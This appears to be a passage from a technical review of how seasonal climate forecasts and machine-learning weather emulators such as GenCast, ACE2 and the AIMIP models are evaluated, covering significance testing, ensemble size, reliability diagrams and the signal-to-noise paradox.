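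Siegert and colleagues applied both tests to pairs of seasonal forecasts from the physical model EC-Earth, started each May from 1993 to 2009. In the first four rows of the table, system A starts from average soil and snow conditions and system B from that year's actual conditions. In the last row, system B has a finer grid. The $p$-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the two systems were equally good.

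| Summer forecast, 17 years | $r_A$ | $r_B$ | $r_{AB}$ | $p$, assuming independence | $p$, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, central Europe | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.109 | 0.057 |
| Temperature, eastern Asia | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.097 | 0.053 |
| Temperature, northeastern Brazil | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.023 | below 0.001 |
| Temperature, western Africa | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.371 | 0.026 |
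| El Niño sea temperature | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.287 | 0.019 |

In western Africa, a gain of 0.06 is significant because the two forecasts are nearly identical, while a gain of 0.42 in eastern Asia falls just short of significance. As Siegert and colleagues point out about western Africa, a significant difference may not be useful.

The test that assumes independence is still common, and it tends to miss real differences. Siegert and colleagues simulated two equally good systems and found that, when their forecasts resembled each other, the test gave a significant difference far less than 5% of the time. DelSole (2018), in *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment*, concludes that some real model improvements may have gone undetected for this reason.

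DelSole and Tippett propose a simpler paired test. The evaluator counts how often each forecast was closer to the outcome, then tests the tally as one would test whether a coin is fair. To pass, one forecast would have to be closer in at least 22 of 31 winters. The test works with any score that can be computed for a single winter, such as the squared error, and doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. Correlation can't be computed for a single winter, so it needs the formula above.

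DelSole used the test on forecasts of the Niño 3.4 index two and a half months ahead. An empirical regression on the current value of the index alone, with separate coefficients for each month and lead, was significantly more skilful than most of the physical models in a North American multi-model ensemble.

Pairing helps least where skill is low, because two poor forecasts of the NAO are usually only weakly correlated with each other and so share little sampling error. Siegert and colleagues estimate that detecting a rise in NAO correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 with 80% probability takes about 120 winters, more than ERA5 contains. With 17 winters, if the first system has no skill, the second would need a correlation of about 0.7 for the improvement to be detectable.

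### The effect of ensemble size

Averaging over ensemble members removes random weather from a forecast, so a larger ensemble from the same model scores higher. Suppose that each member's forecast for a winter is a signal, common to all members, plus independent noise. The signal has variance $s^2$ over the years and the noise has variance $n^2$. The mean of $N$ members has variance $s^2 + n^2/N$. Only the signal can covary with the real winter, so the covariance with the observations does not depend on $N$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ensemble mean gives

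$$r_N = r_\infty\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2/N}},$$

where $r_\infty$ is the correlation that an infinitely large ensemble would reach.

In the 132-member GloSea study, the NAO signal had a standard deviation of 2.5 hPa and the noise 7.5 hPa, so the signal variance $s^2$ is 0.1 of the total and the noise variance $n^2$ is 0.9. The researchers estimated $r_\infty$ at 0.46.

| Members | Factor | Expected NAO correlation if $r_\infty = 0.46$ |
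|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 51 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 132 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The formula fits the hindcasts well. The full ensemble reached 0.44, and random subsets of 50 members reached 0.42 on average.

Individual subsets varied much more than the average suggests. Over the same 23 winters, 95% of the 50-member subsets had correlations between 0.30 and 0.53. Two evaluators who each ran the same model 50 times could therefore report 0.35 and 0.50 without either making a mistake. The spread between independent ensembles is probably somewhat wider, because these subsets came from one pool of 132 members and share many of them.

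Small ensembles also weaken the paired test. If two systems had exactly the same signal, the correlation between their 20-member means would be only $0.1/(0.1+0.045) = 0.69$, because their noise differs. With 51 members it would be 0.85. If the systems' correlations with the observations are 0.4 and 0.5, this increase from 0.69 to 0.85 alone roughly halves the number of years needed to detect the difference.

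### GenCast's North Atlantic Oscillation scores before and after revision

These uncertainties affected a published result in the seasonal GenCast study. When Antonio and colleagues added ten winters to their preprint's record, GenCast's NAO correlation in runs with a persisted ocean was no longer statistically significant. SEAS5's correlation was not significant in either version. The intervals in the table come from Fisher's formula.

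| NAO correlation, 20 members | 21 winters (preprint) | 31 winters (journal) |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast, persisted ocean | 0.37 (−0.07 to 0.69) | 0.27 (−0.09 to 0.57) |
| SEAS5 | 0.25 (−0.20 to 0.62) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.52) |
| GenCast, observed ocean | 0.42 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.68) |

GenCast's correlation of 0.37 in the preprint was barely significant. Antonio and colleagues used a one-sided test of whether the correlation is above zero. With 21 winters, a correlation must reach 0.369 to pass. With 31 winters, the threshold drops to 0.30, but GenCast's correlation fell below that.

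If the NAO varied about as much in the added winters as in the others, both systems must have had correlations near zero in the added winters, roughly 0.06 for GenCast and 0.10 for SEAS5. Those winters may have been hard to predict, or both systems may have been unlucky. A single winter can also have a large effect on the correlation in so short a record. A winter 2.5 standard deviations from normal accounts for about 30% of the observed variance in a record of 21 winters and about 20% in one of 31. In the winter of 2009/10, when the NAO was extremely negative, GenCast's forecast was unusually negative, while SEAS5's was close to zero.

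Neither the preprint nor the journal version supports a ranking of GenCast and SEAS5. The difference between two correlations is not necessarily significant just because one is significant and the other is not. If the two ensemble means had a correlation of 0.69 with each other, as in the calculation above, the paired statistic $T$ would be about 0.7 for the preprint's gap and 0.5 for the journal's, far below the required 2. A companion formula in the paper by Siegert and colleagues gives an interval of −0.21 to 0.35 for the difference in the journal version, so GenCast could be clearly better than SEAS5 or clearly worse.

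Ensemble size explains little of the gap between SEAS5's correlation of 0.20 and the 0.43 that Antonio and colleagues cite for its full 51 members. Going from 20 to 51 members should raise an expected correlation of 0.20 only to about 0.22. The 0.43 actually comes from 25-member hindcasts and an NAO index based on 500 hPa height. With an index based on the surface pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores, as in the GenCast study, the same hindcasts give 0.30. The 0.20 and 0.43 also cover different years.

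According to Antonio and colleagues, correlations from different 20-member ensembles of one model can vary by 0.2 or more, and the main result should probably just be that "GenCast has a comparable performance to SEAS5". The preprint's abstract described "significantly higher skill" in some areas at higher latitudes, but the journal version drops "significantly". "Comparable" is a fair reading of the evidence if it means that the study could not detect a difference. Showing that two systems are equally good would take far more winters.

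### Thousands of map points tested at once

Seasonal studies usually publish maps on which dots or hatching mark the points where a result is significant at the 5% level. A global 1° map has about 65,000 points. If two systems were equally good everywhere, about 3,200 points would still be marked as significant by chance. Neighbouring points share the same weather, so these false positives form patches that look like physical features.

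Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, criticises the habit of testing every point in isolation and then explaining the patches. The abstract recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of marked points that are spurious. In the usual procedure, the evaluator sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

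$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and marks that point and all those before it. With 1,000 points and $\alpha = 0.1$, a lone point needs a $p$-value of 0.0001, but 200 points qualify together if the 200th has a $p$-value of 0.02 or less. Wilks reports that the method is only modestly sensitive to correlation between neighbouring points.

Another check is whether the map as a whole has more significant points than chance would produce. In the soil and snow experiment, system B was significantly better at 443 of 6,964 land points, or 6.4%. If the points were independent, the probability of getting that many by chance would be about 2 in 10 million. But Siegert and colleagues estimate that the map contains only about 90 independent regions, and it would need at least 725 for 6.4% to be convincing. From the map alone, we therefore can't rule out that realistic soil conditions made no difference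 anywhere.

The averages over the four regions in the earlier table are better evidence, since they involve only four tests. A simple correction for four tests is to require a $p$-value below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Northeastern Brazil easily meets this threshold, but western Africa does not.

The GenCast maps mark significance at the 95% level for each point separately, and the methods section describes no correction for multiple testing. The mountain ranges where GenCast seemed to beat SEAS5 also changed when the ten winters were added, as expected if some of the apparent gains were due to chance. The tropical temperature result is much more reliable, because SEAS5 is ahead by 0.13 on average over the whole region.

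### Choosing the region, season or model version after seeing the scores

The same problem arises without a map if someone looks at several results and reports the best. With ten independent tests and no real effect, the probability that at least one has a $p$-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. *P values and the search for significance*, a statistics article, notes that the problem is the same even if nobody ran the other tests. For example, a researcher who sees a promising patch over Siberia and then tests only Siberia has used the data to choose the test.

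The choice of season affects a comparison as much as the choice of region. In *HClimRep-Ocean*, surface temperature errors 15 days ahead were largest for forecasts that started in local summer. The developers warn that testing in a single season could misstate the error by nearly a factor of two and would change how the emulator ranks against persistence. A developer who tests only in winter for lack of time may therefore unintentionally publish a misleading score.

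Developers of learned models can also choose among checkpoints, the versions of a network saved at different stages of training. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true NAO correlation of 0.3, and a developer scores them on 23 winters and keeps the best. If the errors in their scores were independent, the best checkpoint would score about 0.51. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so a correlation of 0.8 between those errors is more realistic, and the best checkpoint would then score about 0.40. The extra 0.1 would disappear in new winters, and it is larger than the gap between GenCast and SEAS5 in the journal version.

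Researchers can avoid selection bias by fixing the region, season, index and model version before scoring, or by choosing them on one set of years and publishing the score from another. The second option leaves fewer years for the published score, and few are available to begin with.

### Longer hindcasts and larger ensembles

Siegert and colleagues recommend hindcasts of about 40 years, which would be long enough to detect many improvements in temperature forecasts but not in NAO forecasts. Emulators make longer hindcasts practical. GenCast takes about half an hour to produce a four-month run on one graphics processor, so running 51 members for each of the about 86 winters since 1940 would take roughly 90 days on one processor, and far less on several.

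But running more winters does not create more unseen winters, and a network trained on most of ERA5 has few left. The physical benchmark can also limit the comparison, since de Burgh-Day and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run GC5 over the full 38 years of their longer test. Developers could leave whole decades out of training, but the network would then be trained on fewer El Niños.

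A longer record may also mix periods with different predictability. Slides from the Belmont Forum's *Seasonal Predictions Confidence and Multi Decadal* (2018) plot one hindcast's NAO correlation in moving 30-year windows of the twentieth century, under the heading of multi-decadal variability in skill. One possible reason for such variability is that positive NAO winters are easier to predict. In the GloSea study, forecasts distinguished the most positive fifth of NAO winters from the rest with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 means no skill, but scored only 0.53 for the most negative fifth. The system would then score higher over a period with many positive winters, but each fifth contains only four or five winters, so the difference is uncertain. A long hindcast estimates average skill over the whole record more precisely, but the next 20 winters may be easier or harder to predict than that average.

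Larger ensembles bring a system's correlation closer to its limit and make the result depend less on which members happen to be drawn. With GloSea's signal and noise, going from 20 to 51 members removes more than half of the gap to that limit, and going beyond 132 adds almost nothing. Adding members does not correct a wrong response to El Niño or a poor assumption about the ocean, because all members share those errors.

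Very large ensembles are most useful for extremes. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) compares the highest temperatures in an ensemble of learned forecasts with those in a 50-member physical ensemble and in ERA5. An ensemble's maximum keeps rising as members are added, so the study uses the 99.9th percentile, which stabilizes as the ensemble grows. Fifty members are too few to estimate that percentile without extrapolating. The observations cover only one summer, regardless of the ensemble's size.

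## Reliability of forecast probabilities

Forecasters usually turn an ensemble into a probability by counting members. If 7 of 20 members simulate a winter that would rank in the warmest third of past winters, the forecast probability of a warm winter is 35%.

In forecasting, reliability means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the winters given a 35% chance of being warm, about 35% should turn out warm. This differs from the everyday sense of the word, which is dependability. About one in ten of the stochastic NeuralGCM runs broke down, which is a problem of dependability. A system that delivers its forecast on time every month is still unreliable in the forecasting sense if it gives an 80% chance to events that happen half the time.

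### How to read a reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator chooses an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a winter in the warmest third at a given place, and groups past forecasts by the stated probability of that event. The evaluator then plots how often the event happened in each group against the stated probability. If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie on the diagonal. The table gives an invented example with 300 forecasts.

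| Stated probability of a warm winter | Forecasts | Warm winters | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 30% | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 70% | 50 | 24 | 48% |

Warm winters were more common when the stated probability was higher, so the forecasts contain some information. But when the stated probability rose from 10% to 70%, the frequency of warm winters rose only from 24% to 48%, a slope of 0.4. Forecasters call a slope below 1 overconfidence, because the probabilities differ from the average by more than the outcomes justify, and a slope above 1 underconfidence.

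The Brier score measures the cost. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Let $c$ be the average frequency of the event, $V$ the variance of the stated probabilities and $b$ the slope. If the points lie on a straight line and the stated probabilities average $c$, the wrong probabilities add $(1-b)^2V$ to climatology's score, and the differences in frequency between the groups take $b^2V$ off it. The skill against climatology is therefore

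$$S = \frac{(2b-1)\,V}{c\,(1-c)}.$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.046 and $c$ is one third, so the skill is −0.04. Always forecasting a one-in-three chance would have scored slightly better.

The skill is zero at a slope of 0.5, whatever the values of $V$ and $c$. Forecasters draw a line with that slope on the diagram, halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at the average frequency, and call it the no-skill line.

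Climatology has a single point on the reliability diagram, at one third on both axes. It is perfectly reliable, because a third of winters fall in the warmest third, but it gives the same probability every year. A useful forecast also needs resolution, meaning that the observed frequency differs between groups of forecasts with different probabilities.

### What recalibration can repair

A forecast can correlate well with the outcomes and still give bad probabilities. Suppose an ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.6 with winter temperature and the right amplitude. Real winters then scatter around it with a standard deviation 0.8 times the year-to-year standard deviation. If the members scatter by only 0.2 in the same units, the ensemble gives a 2% chance of a warm winter in years when its mean is zero, although the true chance is 30%. When its mean is +0.6, the ensemble gives 80% and the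 true chance is 58%. The correlation is 0.6 whatever the members' spread, so the fault would not show on a map of correlations.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities using past forecasts and their outcomes. Here the forecaster would widen the ensemble and, in the table, replace 10, 30, 50 and 70% with 24, 32, 40 and 48%. This moves the points onto the diagonal and raises the skill from −0.04 to +0.03. Recalibration adds no information to the forecasts. Just under half the winters in the top group were warm, and rescaling the probabilities does not help identify which ones. The correlation between the probabilities and the outcomes stays the same.

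Even the small gain in skill is an optimistic estimate, because the correction was fitted and scored on the same few dozen winters. It may work less well in new ones.

### Why small ensembles look overconfident

A perfectly reliable system can produce a flat diagram if its ensemble is small. Suppose that the true chance of a warm winter is one third every year. A 20-member ensemble will by luck put it at 20% in some years and 50% in others, but warm winters will be equally common after both forecasts. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive the slope that a reliable ensemble of $m$ members should have, where $p$ is the stated probability:

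$$b_{\mathrm{expected}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[p(1-p)\big]}{(m-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

The formula for the expected slope needs no observations. Spaeth and Roberts applied it to ECMWF's 10-member hindcasts of weekly temperature four weeks ahead. For the warmest third, the measured slope was 0.592 and the expected slope 0.586. For the middle third, both were 0.128. The small ensemble therefore explains the flattening, which a reader of the diagram might have blamed on the model. In a small set of hindcasts with 100 members, the slope for the middle third was about 0.70, compared with 0.11 with 10 members.

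In the invented example, the formula gives an expected slope of 0.80 for 20 members. The measured slope is 0.4, so most of its shortfall from 1 would be genuine overconfidence.

The expected slope also depends on how predictable the quantity is. If forecasts and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, a reliable 20-member ensemble should have a slope of about 0.8 when its mean correlates at 0.5 with the outcomes. At a correlation of about 0.22, the slope falls to 0.5, which puts a reliable ensemble on the no-skill line.

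### GenCast's reliability diagrams

Antonio and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for SEAS5, GenCast with a persisted ocean and GenCast with an observed ocean, using 20 members for each. They removed linear trends from the forecasts and the observations separately, then calculated the limits of the lowest and highest thirds of winters for each grid cell. The table describes the diagrams from the journal version.

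| Winter average | GenCast, persisted ocean | GenCast, observed ocean | SEAS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Close to the no-skill line | Near the diagonal, especially for the warmest third | Near the diagonal |
| Sea level pressure | Some skill for the highest third at stated probabilities above 60%, none for the lowest third | A little better | Best, especially for the highest third |
| Precipitation | On or below the no-skill line | Mostly near the no-skill line, better above 60% | Mostly near the no-skill line, better above 60% |

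Ensemble size cannot explain the temperature result for the persisted ocean. GenCast's regional correlations for temperature were between 0.37 and 0.63, so a reliable 20-member ensemble should have had a slope well above 0.5.

The toy ocean used earlier, whose anomalies keep 90% of their correlation from month to month, shows how persistence produces overconfidence. If the starting anomaly is +1, every member still responds to the full anomaly in month four, and 73% of a large ensemble ends up in the warmest third. By then the real anomaly has faded to 0.66 on average and may be well above or below that, so the true chance is only 54%. With a starting anomaly of −1, the ensemble gives a 2% chance of the warmest third, while the true chance is 13%. The members differ in their weather but share one ocean, so their spread leaves out the uncertainty about the ocean. In the toy model, giving each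 member a damped anomaly plus a random disturbance of the right size would make the probabilities reliable without changing the correlation of a large ensemble.

The preprint described the persisted run as overconfident, while the journal version emphasises that it has little skill relative to climatology. A reliability slope near 0.5 means both. The preprint's only diagrams were for temperature above the lowest third, in forecasts started from 2004 to 2024. The persisted run was furthest from the diagonal at low stated probabilities of this event, where GenCast gave too high a chance of a cold winter. In the preprint, the run with the observed ocean was closer to the diagonal than SEAS5. Antonio and colleagues call the two comparable after adding ten more winters and more events.

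The observed-ocean result shows that GenCast, though trained on 12-hour steps, can still produce a realistic spread of seasonal temperatures after four months if it is given the correct ocean conditions. It does not show that GenCast can make reliable seasonal forecasts in real time.

As with the correlations, temperature is an easy test when the modeller supplies the observed ocean. Over the sea, nearly all members then agree and are right, so these cases lie near the diagonal however well the model simulates the atmosphere. If the diagrams pool land and sea, as they seem to, much of the good result may come from the sea. Pressure depends less directly on the water below, and supplying the observed ocean helped pressure forecasts only a little.

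The precipitation diagrams are harder to interpret because GenCast's regional correlations were only between 0.14 and 0.30 when it was run with a persisted ocean. Even a reliable 20-member ensemble with such correlations would lie fairly close to the no-skill line. Neither GenCast nor SEAS5 gave precipitation probabilities of much use with 20 members, and the diagrams cannot show whether a larger ensemble would have done better.

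### The signal-to-noise paradox

Forecasts of the winter NAO tend to have the opposite fault, with probabilities too close to climatology. In a perfect ensemble, the real winter is statistically just another member, so the ensemble mean should predict the real winter as well as it predicts a member left out of the average. In physical models, it often predicts the real NAO better than it predicts the model's own members, so the real world seems more predictable than the model. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox.

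They measure it with the ratio of predictable components. With the signal variance $s^2$ and noise variance $n^2$ of the previous section, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{RPC} = \frac{r_\infty}{\sqrt{s^2/(s^2+n^2)}}.$$

One test of reliability divides the correlation between a very large ensemble's mean and the real winters by the correlation between that mean and the model's own members. A reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1. *Seasonal predictions of the Winter North Atlantic oscillation* reports correlations of 0.46 and 0.31 for the 132-member GloSea ensemble, a ratio of about 1.5.

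From those numbers, one can calculate that in a winter when the predictable signal is two standard deviations above average, the ensemble gives a 58% chance that the NAO will be in its highest third, but the real chance is 71%. A large ensemble with this fault has a slope above 1 on a reliability diagram. Forecasters could correct the fault by enlarging the ensemble mean's anomalies.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of real winters. When the GloSea researchers resampled the 23 years, the 95% interval was 0.06 to 0.77 for the numerator and 0.23 to 0.37 for the denominator. The paradox disappeared in 21% of the samples.

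The GloSea researchers found a firmer result in the 11 winters with the strongest El Niño or La Niña conditions, when the correlation was 0.72 and the numerator exceeded the denominator in more than 99% of the samples. But 11 winters are very few, and their resampled interval for the correlation, 0.58 to 0.84, is much narrower than the 0.21 to 0.92 from Fisher's formula, so the evidence is probably weaker than the 99% suggests.

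The estimated ratio also depends on the method used to calculate it, as Roberts (2026) shows in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*. The original method estimates the signal from the variance of the ensemble mean, which still contains noise, and uses a correlation that this noise lowers. With 20 members and GloSea's signal, Roberts's formulas imply that this method would turn a true ratio of 1.5 into about 1.0, hiding the paradox. A comparison between an emulator and a physical model therefore needs the same method and, unless that method corrects for ensemble size, the same number of members.

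Checking the ensemble's spread may also miss the fault. With GloSea's numbers, the spread would be only about 6% larger than the error of the ensemble mean, assuming the model's total variability is realistic. McGibbon and colleagues found similarly close agreement between spread and error in their emulator's weather forecasts for 2020. They also ranked the ERA5 value among the nine ensemble members and found each rank almost equally common. These are good results for forecasts up to ten days ahead, but they are weak evidence of whether a seasonal signal has the right strength.

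### ACE2 and the proposed explanations

Kent and colleagues at the Met Office found the same error in ACE2, which predicted the real world better than it predicted its own ensemble members. Antonio and colleagues also report this problem in GenCast, citing NAO forecasts that vary too little from year to year. Their evidence is weaker, because an ensemble mean should vary less than the real NAO. With a correlation of 0.27, the ideal amplitude is 27% of the observed one. GenCast's correlation when run with a persisted ocean was also not significantly different from zero, so its ratio is very uncertain.

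Researchers have proposed several explanations and agree on none:

- **Weak effects of El Niño.** Physical models reproduce the pattern of El Niño's distant effects but make them too weak. The GloSea researchers favour this explanation. They calculate that the signal would have to grow from 2.5 to 3.9 hPa, or the noise shrink from 7.5 to 4.9 hPa, to remove the paradox. Only the larger signal leaves a realistic total variability.
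- **Weak feedback from storms.** Storms can help to keep the jet stream in a shifted position. If a model underestimates this effect, its seasonal signals will be too weak.
- **Circulation patterns that fade too quickly.** The atmosphere may tend to stay in a few preferred patterns, and models may leave them too soon. The GloSea researchers do not rule this out, but they find that a stronger signal alone would be enough.
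- **Chance.** The real NAO may have followed its predictable part unusually closely in recent decades.

The skill of NAO forecasts varied during the twentieth century, so it is hard to rule out chance or a change in predictability over time. The GloSea researchers cite earlier work in which periods of high skill coincided with a positive average NAO.

ACE2 does not use the approximations that physical models use for clouds or small-scale waves, so errors in those approximations cannot directly explain its weak signal. This makes explanations that depend on a particular piece of model physics somewhat less likely. But ACE2 has a fairly coarse grid, and Kent and colleagues gave it a persisted ocean that could not respond to the winds. Its result is also not independent confirmation of the paradox, because they tested it on the same 23 winters as GloSea. If the NAO was unusually easy to predict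 in those winters, any skilful model would show the paradox.

The shared error limits how well a physical benchmark can test an emulator. If ACE2 and GloSea have similar NAO spreads and similar ratios, the comparison will look like a success even though both systems give underconfident probabilities. Detecting this error requires observations, and 23 winters give only an imprecise estimate of it.

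An upper limit on skill estimated from a physical model can also be wrong. Researchers often estimate how predictable a season is by using the ensemble mean to predict one of the model's own members. For the NAO in GloSea, this gives a correlation limit of 0.31, but the same ensemble reached a correlation of 0.44 with the real winters. An evaluator who trusted the limit might wrongly suspect that an emulator with a correlation of 0.45 had memorised the test years.

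## Performance outside the historical record

Every score discussed so far comes from the climate of the past few decades, and much of that period was in the emulators' training data. A forecaster needs the emulator to work next winter, in a climate slightly warmer than most of the record and perhaps with a combination of ocean and stratospheric conditions that has occurred only once in the record or never.

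Machine-learning researchers call conditions out-of-sample if the network never trained on them but their values lie within the range it has seen, and out-of-distribution if their values lie beyond that range. Next winter will be mostly out-of-sample, whereas a world with an ocean 4 °C warmer is out-of-distribution. A network that forecasts next winter well may not perform well in that warmer world.

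### Eight learned models over the same ocean

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tests learned models in both kinds of conditions. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models from six groups. The groups could train only on ERA5 data from 1979–2014. They then ran each model five times, continuously from October 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed monthly sea surface temperature and sea ice. The test period was 2015–2024. Like GenCast's run with the observed ocean, these simulations are not forecasts, because they use ocean observations that would not have been available in advance.

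The models work in different ways. ACE2.1-ERA5, a variant of ACE2, takes six-hour steps, and MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland, takes one-month steps. Nvidia's cBottle generates separate snapshots of weather that fit given ocean conditions, rather than stepping forward in time. NeuralGCM entered two versions that share one simulated atmosphere, and the ArchesWeather group entered a deterministic and a probabilistic model. The last entry, DLESyM, broke the rules slightly because its training data ran to June 2016, a year and a half into the test period.

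Most of the eight had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, the physical model that SamudrACE learned from. This comparison favours the learned models, partly because they were trained on ERA5, while nobody tuned GFDL-CM4 to match it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ERA5's average rainfall is wrong by 0.5 mm a day and that a physical model's is also wrong by 0.5, in unrelated places. An emulator that copied ERA5 perfectly would be as far from the truth as the physical model. Scored against ERA5, the emulator would have an error of 0 and the physical model an error of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$.

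Learned models trained on ERA5 have an advantage when they are also scored against it, and how much this matters depends on the variable. When Kochkov and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with a physical model, they acknowledged the advantage but judged ERA5's errors small next to those of the models, which is reasonable for temperature. Henn and colleagues are more cautious about rainfall, which observations constrain poorly in ERA5. Over 1979–2014, ERA5 has an intensifying rain belt in the central tropical Pacific that neither GFDL-CM4 nor most of the learned models reproduce. Independent rainfall records do not fully support ERA5's trends, so the mismatch may not be an error in GFDL-CM4.

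The other reason is that the GFDL-CM4 run stops in 2014, so the comparison with a physical model covers only the learned models' training years. A small average error over those years mainly shows a good fit to the training data. A modeller could reduce GFDL-CM4's average error to zero by subtracting it from the output, as weather centres do with their hindcasts. It would be more informative to correct GFDL-CM4 on 1979–2014 and score both kinds of model on 2015–2024, but that needs a longer run. The learned models tended to have larger errors in the test period than in training, by amounts that varied between models.

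The models differed less in their response to El Niño. Henn and colleagues computed how much local temperature and rainfall change in each model per degree of warming in the Niño 3.4 region. The errors were small over the tropical oceans and, for most models, slightly smaller than GFDL-CM4's. The models' day-to-day variability was typically 2 to 10% too weak, whereas GFDL-CM4's was too strong for many variables.

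ERA5 warms markedly in 2015–2024, and most of the learned models were too cold in those years. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models followed the warming fairly well, but ACE2.1-ERA5, MD-1.5 and cBottle underestimated it. ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 also underestimated the trend within their training years.

Such a fault would affect a seasonal forecast even after the usual bias correction. In the invented region described earlier, which warms by 0.02 °C a year, an emulator that captures half the trend falls behind by 0.01 °C a year. If a forecasting centre corrects the emulator with hindcasts centred on 2005, the forecasts for 2026 are still about 0.2 °C too cold, which is as large as the standard deviation of a single year around the trend.

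### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP excluded carbon dioxide and all other human influences on the radiation balance from the models' inputs. The concentration of carbon dioxide has risen every year, so each value corresponds to one date. A flexible network could use it to look up what the atmosphere did at that date, including the timing of major El Niños, and would score well on the training years without having learned how the atmosphere works. After the last training year, concentrations would be higher than any in the training data, and the network would have no matching date to look up.

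Without carbon dioxide, the models can still learn about warming from the ocean, since sea temperatures have risen along with greenhouse gases. But the historical trend cannot show which of the two caused what. Suppose that land temperature follows

$$L = \alpha S + \beta G,$$

where $S$ is the warming of the ocean and $G$ the effect of greenhouse gases, scaled so that both rose equally over the record. If land warmed by 1.5 °C for each degree of ocean warming, the trend requires only that $\alpha + \beta = 1.5$. A network with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$ fits the trend as well as one with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1.5$. If a modeller then warms the ocean by 4 °C and leaves the gases alone, one network warms the land by 6 °C and the other not at all. Year-to-year changes in the ocean help to separate the two effects, but most of them come from El Niño, whose pattern differs from that of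 long-term warming.

Leaving out the carbon dioxide input $G$ removes the ambiguity but also some useful information. An earlier ACE2, which received carbon dioxide, reproduced the historical warming that ACE2.1-ERA5 missed, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. The two versions also differ in their training years and network details, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The earlier version's success also does not show that it had learned the greenhouse effect, because a network that used carbon dioxide only as an indicator of the date would have reproduced the same warming.

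The rule also complicates the comparison with physical models, which now usually receive the greenhouse gas history in runs with observed sea temperatures. GFDL-CM4 followed the training-period trend well, probably helped by information the learned models did not have.

### Warming the whole ocean by 2 °C and 4 °C

AIMIP also asked the groups to repeat their simulations once with every sea surface temperature raised by 2 °C and once with a 4 °C increase. Physical models consistently simulate air over the sea warming by about as much as the water and land warming more, partly because dry ground loses less of the extra heat through evaporation.

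| Model | Sea temperature supplied over land and ice | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to the warmed ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Merged with learned land and ice values | Close to ERA5 | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the sea, warmed with it | Close to ERA5 | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather (two models) | Constant, not warmed | Close to ERA5 | General warming, no extra over land |
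| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Merged with land and ice surface temperature | Too weak | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |
| cBottle | Constant, not warmed | Too weak | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |
| MD-1.5 | Constant, not warmed | Too weak | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |

The models' predictions differed far more than in the historical runs. Three models simulated cooler continents in response to a warmer ocean, which is physically implausible. The models' rainfall predictions also differed, although most matched GFDL-CM4 in predicting wetter tropical rain belts.

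Henn and colleagues looked for a cause in how each model fills in sea surface temperature over land, where none exists. A fill value held constant while the ocean warms could create a false contrast at the coast. That might explain the results of cBottle and MD-1.5, but ArchesWeather used the same method without cooling the land, and ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled it without using a constant. The network's design and its sensitivity to large-scale changes in the input must therefore matter as well. DLESyM did well, but its developers warmed the fill values over land along with the ocean, so part of its land warming may come directly from the input.

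In the table, the three models that underestimated the warming of 2015–2024 are the same three that cooled the land. Counting the two NeuralGCM versions as one model and the ArchesWeather pair as another gives six models, and the probability that two sets of three would match by chance is 1 in 20. This is modest evidence that testing a model's trend on unseen recent years helps to predict its behaviour in a much warmer world. The test was not sufficient, since ArchesWeather passed it and then missed the extra warming over land.

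The 4 °C experiment is a severe test, and Henn and colleagues say a poor result may not indicate how useful a model is in a climate close to today's. A seasonal forecaster could reasonably use an emulator that fails the test, provided it isn't also used to estimate the climate of 2100.

### Warming one patch at a time

The patch experiments that Bretherton mentions test the same ability with smaller changes. In *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) warmed and cooled each of 109 patches of sea by up to 2 °C in the ERA5-trained ACE2. They ran each case for 12 years, for a total of 2,616 simulated years, and recorded the change in the planet's energy balance at the top of the atmosphere.

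ACE2's map of how local warming affects the planet's energy loss resembled the average of five physical models, but with weaker local effects. Warming the western tropical Pacific increased the energy loss, and warming the low-cloud regions of the eastern Pacific reduced it. ACE2 learned these responses from reanalysis alone, without training on isolated warm patches.

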